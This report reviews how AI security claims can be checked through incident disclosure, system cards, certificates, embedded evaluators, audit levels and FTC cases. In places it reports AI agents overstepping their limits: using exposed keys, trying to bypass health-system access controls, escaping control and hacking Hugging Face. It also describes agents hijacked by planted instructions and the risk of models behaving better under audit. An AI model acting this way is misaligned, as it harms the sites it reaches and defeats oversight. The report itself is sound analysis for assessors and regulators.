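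The Australian government's account needed revision too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national health institute. It was unclear whether the Victorian data should have been accessible. An assessor who relies on an incident report should check for a later version.

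Recent counts are also misleading because incidents take time to become public. All four incidents in the table took more than 80 days. If that is typical, hardly any incidents from the previous three months will be public at any given time, so a vendor can always point to an apparent improvement. Better monitoring may since have shortened the delay, but an assessor should still compare periods that ended at least six months ago, although even that wait would have missed the Opus 4.6 case.

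The developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI admitted in September that its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Its new framework gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This is a sensible way to help other researchers, but a familiar failure might never be reported, even if it happens every day. OpenAI itself warned that the reports don't show how often misbehaviour occurs, according to Kobie's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI discovered the six cases it published that month between 25 May and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so it published them 38 to 114 days after discovery.

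Some incidents probably remain undiscovered, as an expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its July review found three cases, and a fourth emerged only later. By then it had searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer that had searched none would have had no incidents to disclose. Penalising companies for the number of incidents they disclose would therefore discourage them from searching. Regulators would do better to ask how much a company searched and how quickly it told the victims.

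### Why AI incidents are hard to investigate

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. The workshop summary, IR 8621, describes problems at each stage of an investigation.

Detection is hard because ordinary security tools watch networks, computers and user accounts. ExecutiveGov explains that these tools may not capture a prompt injection or an unauthorised action by an agent. For example, if an agent that is allowed to read a file and send email is tricked into sending that file to a stranger, each step can look legitimate. Participants wanted records of the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

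Even a detected incident can be hard to reproduce, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Suppose an attack works in 5% of attempts. An investigator who repeats it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, and might wrongly conclude that the customer made a mistake. The developer may also have updated the model since the incident. The investigator needs the exact version, the settings and everything the model read, which are available only if someone saved them before knowing they would matter.

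Determining who is responsible for an incident takes evidence from several companies. A hospital might buy an AI agent from a reseller that runs another company's model on a third company's servers. Each company may hold part of the record, and the hospital may have no right to see any of it. Workshop participants therefore recommended contracts that require suppliers to keep evidence, allow audits and report incidents. Without a record of what the agent read, investigators cannot distinguish an attack, in which an outsider planted an instruction, from a control incident, in which the agent acted without one.

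MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between saving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them. A hospital that stores every conversation with its assistant creates a new collection of medical data that could be stolen. It could reduce the risk by keeping full records briefly and only summaries after that, but an investigation that started two months later, as OpenAI's did, would then find little.

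IR 8621 summarises what participants said, so it is good evidence of what experienced people find difficult, but not of how common each problem is. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop by Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a mandatory federal repository of reports that officials can investigate, along with an anonymous channel for engineers. Mandatory reporting would raise $r$, the share of noticed incidents that get recorded, but would not capture attacks that nobody notices.

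### What practitioners know about these attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft, is the best-known early survey of the people who build and protect AI systems. They interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They asked whether the organisation secured its machine learning systems and which attack would harm it most.

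Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Three said they secured their systems, 22 said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction's figure of 25 out of 28 lacking the right tools seems to include the three government bodies. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with everyday threats such as malware.

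Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already protected against these attacks. Organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to have dealt with the problem. A vendor with such beliefs could test nothing and still tell a customer in good faith that its product is secure. An assessor can find this out by asking who tested the product and for which attacks, and by not accepting a supplier's name as an answer.

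Poisoning was the interviewees' most common concern, chosen by ten of the 28 organisations. Only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. These totals need some caution because the published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. It had no startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields and ten were cybersecurity organisations. Such a sample probably knew more about attacks than the average company, which makes the result more worrying for its time. But the interviews took place before prompt injection had a name, and awareness has very likely risen since.

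Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later ran a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), which asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and how concerned they were. People who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threat differently from those who didn't, so answers about risk partly reflect the respondent's knowledge. In a 2024 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues compared real systems with the assumptions in research papers. They found that all six attacks they considered could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders rarely have. The second finding supports part of Eykholt and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers.

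The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* from IBM, which sells security services, covers 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach of some kind. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered one. The 13% is therefore not the share of all companies whose AI has been hacked, though a security vendor could easily present it that way. Of the organisations with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper controls on who could access their AI systems, so many of these cases may have involved ordinary failures, such as a stolen password, rather than the attacks that NIST's guidance describes.

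Respondents can report only the attacks they know about. A company with good monitoring may report five attacks while a company with no monitoring reports zero, and the survey will make the second company look safer. The 8% who said they didn't know may have given the most accurate answer. A survey could partly correct for this by asking how the organisation would detect a prompt injection before asking whether it has had one.

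## Outside evaluations, audits and certificates

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the company's tests of it. Much of what outsiders know about how well the leading models resist attack comes from these cards. Some are quite informative, such as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave separate results for writing code and operating a computer.

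### What readers of a system card can't check

Developers rarely publish the attacks they used, so readers can't repeat the tests. Withholding them is sensible, since criminals could copy the attacks and other developers could train their models on them. But readers have to trust the developer about how hard the testers tried, what counted as a successful attack, and whether the tested model had the same settings as the one being sold.

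Readers also can't see the results a developer left out. Suppose attacks succeed against a model 5% of the time, and its developer runs five sets of 100 attacks. There is about a 47% chance that attacks succeed 2% of the time or less in at least one set. If the developer publishes only that set, the figure is accurate for that set but less than half the true rate. The choice of which setting to report can matter even more. If Anthropic had published only the coding result for Opus 4.6, readers wouldn't have known how much more often attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer.

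Some system cards include tests by outsiders, but the developer decides which tests to include. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI wrote that three outside laboratories had tested early versions of its o3 model and that it reported such findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Outside tests may also have little to do with security claims. OpenAI lists external tests of GPT-5 that covered deception, long periods of independent work and hacking ability, which measure what the model can do rather than whether someone else can hijack it.

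A developer may also keep a fuller version for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the true figure plausibly exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That dispute was about research speed, but readers of a public security chapter would be no better able to tell that the private version differed.

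Outsiders can also find flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other parts of the product blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, which let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that knew only ordinary cybersecurity, or only language models, might well have stopped before finding this attack.

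### Certificates, product assessments and attempts to break in

Vendors use "assurance" for different kinds of outside work. An auditor may certify how an organisation manages AI, an assessor may compare a product with written requirements, or a team of attackers may try to break the product.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, is the basis for many of the management certificates. The auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. These checks are useful because a well-run company will probably fix a reported flaw sooner. But the auditor can complete them without testing how the model responds to an attack, such as a malicious email.

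Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The same month, the US AI Safety Institute published the study in which new attacks hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of cases. These results don't conflict, because the certificate covered Anthropic's management practices, while the study tested whether particular attacks worked.

A product assessment bears more directly on a security claim. ETSI's TS 104 216 sets out how to check an AI system against ETSI's baseline security requirements, and the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Providers of hiring software can generally carry out the AI Act's assessment themselves, so a completed assessment doesn't mean that an outsider has examined the product.

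For the CV-scoring system in David C's example, a management auditor would ask who in the company is responsible for the risks of letting it read strangers' documents, and a product assessor would ask for the records of prompt injection tests. Only an attacker would hide a sentence in a CV to see whether the candidate gets an interview.

### Lessons from Common Criteria and cryptographic modules

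Buyers of smart cards, firewalls and operating systems have had product certificates for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a vendor writes down what its product protects and against whom, then pays an accredited laboratory to check those claims. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Many certificates give an assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is.

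Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in October 2002. The requirements were written for a well-managed organisation without hostile users, and they called for protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. Ten months later the Blaster worm spread over the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and related systems. The certificate was still accurate, but it didn't cover the attackers many customers faced. Microsoft had also received it more than two and a half years after releasing the product, when it was already selling the successor.

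NIST and its Canadian partner validate cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Around the start of 2010, the German firm SySS showed that it could unlock several USB sticks with validated encryption without knowing the password. The encryption was fine, but the validation didn't cover the program on the user's computer that checked the password and then sent the stick the same unlocking code every time. A certified prompt filter could fail in a similar way if the agent it protects also reads documents that never pass through the filter.

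Delay can make validation counterproductive. A vendor that repairs a validated module may need a new validation, and the wait has sometimes been longer than a year. Customers then have to choose between the validated version and the repaired one. The problem would be much worse for AI models, which developers may update every few weeks.

The applicant also chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory known for strictness may lose customers. It's hard to say how much harm this does. In 2024 the French firm NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon's security chips that about 80 Common Criteria evaluations had missed over 14 years. But the attack required physical possession of the device and expensive equipment, so honest, well-paid experts could have missed it too.

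Under the Common Criteria, the vendor's statement of its security claims and assumptions is normally public. This practice is well worth copying for AI certificates, because buyers could then see whether the laboratory had assumed that users would not attack the system.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

A tester who can only send messages to a product can prove that an attack works with a single success. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may have resisted it, a filter may have caught the message, or the company may have noticed the tester and blocked the account.

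An evaluator who knows the design and sees the filter's scores can adapt the attack, so an attack that still fails is better evidence that the system is secure. With the model's weights, the evaluator can also test the model without its filters, use its internal calculations to search for attacks, and retrain it slightly to find out whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Testing versions saved during training can show when a problem first appeared.

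Assessors need access to records and staff to check claims about the company, because querying its models cannot show whether its monitoring covers every system or what happened after the last alarm. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

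Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose long before any final version existed. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to place its own staff inside developers, so it benefits if people accept this argument. But the argument seems right for incidents like these. Testing a finished product is still the most direct way to check a claim that it resists prompt injection.

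Outside evaluators also need enough time to make use of their access. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

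### The evaluator agreements of 2026

CAISI has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and three more joined in May 2026. Taxpayers fund the work, so the centre doesn't rely on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation because the agreements are voluntary. The centre announced the agreements without publishing their terms, so outsiders can't tell what a developer may redact or delay. It has also stopped publishing its findings, so the public now learns about its tests mainly from the companies it tested.

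METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much more open. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

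METR pays for its own part, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these rights. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, also works on different terms, because Anthropic pays for its work directly. If a company says "independent evaluators" examined its model, an assessor should ask what terms they worked under.

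Even when an evaluator has the right to publish, readers may have little to check. In November METR published a separate study, begun before the October arrangement, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. This is a reasonable defence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, although the study's disclosure at least makes them aware of this.

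OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the actual terms are narrower. They also differ between the four:

- Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, can request redactions and bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.
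- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine their developer's control. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains, but will also publish findings.

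Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. But they also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

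In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones is harsher, but its parent company is suing OpenAI.

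| | CAISI and five developers | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US taxpayers | METR | Transluce takes no fee and METR takes no money from AI companies; a buyer should ask about Apollo and Goodfire |
| What the developer can withhold or delay | The centre hasn't published the terms | Information in narrow categories | Confidential information; for Transluce, results on internal-only models; for Apollo, unconfirmed remarks by staff |
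| Who may publish | The centre has stopped publishing; developers describe some results | METR, without approval | The assessors, within these limits |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws. A regulator should check that it has a time limit, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the repair takes.

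Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, before these terms became public, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. Both companies also choose their evaluators, which may matter more than any clause about redactions.

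OpenAI's four assessments examine whether models misbehave on their own and whether OpenAI would notice. None is mainly about attacks by outsiders, so they will provide little evidence that ChatGPT resists prompt injection.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Public evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they have political interests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study leading Chinese models. On 30 September CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

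CAISI tested hijacking by building agents on DeepSeek and American frontier models and planting malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In a separate test using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

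The announcement didn't read like a neutral laboratory report. It quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warning that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called it a political attack and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the models.

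Hartford is right that being easy to hijack doesn't make a model spyware, and people can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers without sending any data to China. But CAISI's hijacking result matters even if there is no backdoor, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is dangerous whoever built it.

A better objection is that the comparison left out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, because CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own servers. In a paper published in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek had described its R1 model's safety as moderate without its risk control system and better with it. Companies that download the model don't get that system, so the result is relevant to them, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's hosted service.

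The 12-fold figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Rises from 1% to 12% and from 8% to 96% are both 12-fold, but a buyer would view them very differently.

The hijacking result is probably right about which models were weaker, despite the politics. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a sceptic with enough computing power can test the same models. Readers of a system card for a closed model can't do this. The political pressure more likely affects which models the centre tests and which results it publishes. The January 2025 study of Claude shows that the centre's staff were once willing to publish embarrassing results about an American model. A buyer comparing suppliers would need such results for both American and Chinese models.

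### Graded audits and the objections to them

Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, set up the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside audits of AI companies normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026), which he wrote with 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, which Fortune (2026) describes as similar to the outside testing that leading companies already allow. At Level 4, auditors would verify claims continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The Decoder reports that Level 4 would be good enough to support an international treaty.

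The proposal covers whole organisations, not just the products they sell. Auditors would look at models in internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. This wider scope would have been useful in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, because neither involved a product that a customer was using. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI.

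The higher levels address what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. An AI company could similarly give auditors a better-protected model than its customers get. An auditor can partly guard against this by choosing when to test and confirming that the model tested is the one customers use.

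The levels would help buyers compare audits, but vendors could misuse them. Like the Common Criteria's levels, they measure how much confidence the audit deserves, so a level 3 audit could still find very poor security. A vendor could also advertise that it is "independently audited" after a level 1 audit that barely examined prompt injection. Anyone who publishes a level should therefore also publish the claim that the auditors checked and what they found.

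Cost is an obvious objection. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on their evaluation partnership. The two companies' combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, about 40 times CAISSI's budget. So most of the money for outside evaluation may come from the companies under evaluation. Skilled people are scarce too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Krell's employer sells security services, but his staffing comparison is hard to dispute. A small company selling a CV filter could hardly afford even one resident examiner,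 so a regulator would have to reserve the deeper audits for the systems that could do the most harm.

Developers also worry that auditors will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Barring them would protect secrets but make experts even scarcer, and being watched could discourage employees from speaking freely. Technology may solve part of this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to work with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a model while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. Such methods could let a tester attack a model without seeing its confidential details or revealing the attacks to the developer. They are less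 likely to help with interviews or internal records, because the auditor has to understand the confidential information to judge the risk.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set minimum conditions for evaluators inside AI companies. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business because it also helps clients adopt Claude. AVERI has potential conflicts of interest too. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and could gain if audits become standard. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability.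 That may be true, but an auditor with the same donors would still have to disclose them.

Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money should fund audits in the long term. Under a pooled scheme, every developer could pay into a fund, and the fund's managers would choose the auditor. A strict auditor would then have much less reason to fear losing the next job, as long as the developers didn't choose the managers.

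## Cases of misleading security claims

Enforcement agencies usually examine a claim after customers have bought the product. But they can demand internal documents, so their cases can reveal what evidence a company had when it made the claim. The three completed cases below come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising.

### The reasonable-basis rule

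In the United States, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that when a company states a fact about its product, buyers assume it has evidence. A company without evidence therefore deceives them into thinking it has some, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

The evidence the FTC requires depends on the claim. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have those tests. If an ad doesn't cite specific evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. Claims about safety features need more evidence. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, they must be supported by scientific evidence that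 qualified people gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts. A filter that protects a hospital's records might count as a safety feature, though its vendor could dispute this.

The FTC requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they advertise it. A vendor that advertises 99% detection in January but runs its first proper test in March has broken this rule, even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may decide not to sue over a true claim, but it won't wait for a company to produce the missing evidence. Approval from an industry body doesn't protect the vendor either.

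The rule's reference to experts is probably its most useful part for AI security. For years, researchers have expected security tests to include adaptive attacks, so an expert witness could testify that a fixed test alone isn't a reasonable basis for a broad claim of protection. Official guidance that calls for adaptive testing would support that testimony.

### IntelliVision's anti-spoofing software

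IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that manufacturers built into home security systems. Residents scan their faces to get in, so a burglar might try holding up a photo of a resident. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection*, the company added a test to check that a face was live, which worked with ordinary cameras because 3D cameras cost too much for most uses. The company promised on its website that the technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

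The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company hadn't done enough testing to support its unqualified claim that a photo can't fool its facial recognition software, and hadn't examined how well the technology worked for different demographic groups. It's hard to see what testing would have been enough to support the claim, since no number of failed attempts can prove that a photo will never work.

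The FTC called IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim "false or misleading, or [...] not substantiated", so it could win by showing that the evidence was inadequate, without alleging that anyone had fooled the software. It made the same charge about the company's claims of zero racial and gender bias.

The FTC alleged outright that two of IntelliVision's other claims had misled customers. The company said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company also claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithms to NIST's public tests in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and by December 2023 they weren't among the 100 best at recognising the right person. Public results from an independent laboratory made the accuracy claim easy to check.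 The complaint cites no such results for spoofing, and NIST's new AI evaluation programme doesn't yet offer them for prompt injection.

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that IntelliVision settled in December 2024 and that the FTC made the order final the next month. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The "Findings" in the FTC's *Decision and Order* cover only the company's identity and address, the FTC's jurisdiction and the public interest in the case. To issue a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, so the case does not prove that the software was easy to spoof.

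The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine, but the FTC says IntelliVision may have to pay up to $51,744 for each violation. Before making a claim about accuracy or spoofing, IntelliVision must have competent and reliable testing to support it. The company must also record the test method, the number and source of the images, and anything that contradicts the results. An assessor could ask any AI vendor for the same records.

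### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sold walk-through scanners to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the scanners use electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. The FTC said Evolv claimed that its AI system would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

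The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Gizmodo reports that after the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. If that means the scanner stopped half of all harmless visitors, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 every morning. Vendors of prompt filters face the same trade-off between detection and false alarms, and can likewise mislead buyers by advertising the detection rate from one setting and the false alarm rate from another.

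Outsiders had raised doubts about Evolv before the FTC acted. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* mentions a freedom of information request by IPVM, a firm that analyses security products, and a BBC report that Evolv's claims of testing and approval by the British government were untrue.

Evolv settled in November 2024, also without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge signed the agreed order on 5 December without a trial. The order, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without enough reliable evidence. The evidence has to be sufficient in light of all the relevant and reliable research, so Evolv can't rely on its best test result and ignore the others.

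Some schools could also cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC presumably thought these customers had been able to judge the product for themselves.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case but disagreed about cancelling contracts. The law they used allows only injunctions against present or future violations. Ferguson argued that cancellation qualified because it stopped Evolv from continuing to enforce contracts it had won through misrepresentation. Holyoak replied that cancellation rewrote existing contracts. Under this law, buyers may get no refund even when the FTC wins.

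SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports that Evolv said it was pleased the FTC hadn't challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. A scanner can be useful and still fall short of its advertising. Investors had also sued, alleging that Evolv had overstated the scanner's effectiveness and improperly counted revenue from unpaid trials. They agreed to a $15 million settlement and asked a court for preliminary approval in April 2026, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. Private lawsuits may have been a greater financial threat to Evolv than the FTC was.

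### Workado's text detector

Workado advertised that its tool could distinguish AI-generated text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's complaint of April 2025. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of human and AI text. The FTC alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing, although Workado had claimed to have developed it on a wide range of material, including blog posts.

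The tool may well have done better on academic text. If the 98% came from such text, the case would resemble Fomin's finding that detectors do worse on data from unfamiliar sources. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The order lets Workado advertise accuracy only if the company has competent and reliable evidence.

### Which claims lead to a case

These three cases can't show how common misleading claims are, because the FTC chooses its cases and its lawyers have good reason to prefer claims that are easy to disprove. "Cannot be fooled" and "98 percent" are much easier to challenge than a technically accurate claim that leaves out how many attempts the attacker made. None of the three cases concerned prompt injection or poisoning, though this doesn't mean vendors describe their protection against these attacks more honestly.

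A settlement also doesn't establish whether a claim was false, because no court tests the evidence. A company may settle because it is guilty, or because a settlement without a fine costs less than a trial. Enforcement can also be slow, so a clean enforcement record is weak evidence that a vendor is honest. IntelliVision's claims of zero bias had been online for about five years before the company removed them in early 2024, and the FTC didn't announce its case until that December.

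Nasr and colleagues broke published defences whose developers may have been honest, so those failures shouldn't be confused with these cases. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, but it does consider whether the company's evidence was reasonable when it made the claim.

### The 2026 investigations

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports. In each subpoena, which ran to more than 50 pages, the agency requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents. Investigators could therefore compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives.

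A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The FTC's 1984 policy was to keep most inquiries into the evidence behind advertising claims private until they ended, so it may be investigating other AI vendors without the public knowing.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

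OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* covered the suit.

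If the case reaches trial, it could establish how precise a safety assurance must be before a company is liable for it. "Constant oversight" is specific enough to compare with monitoring records, while "we take safety seriously" probably isn't. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from any misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

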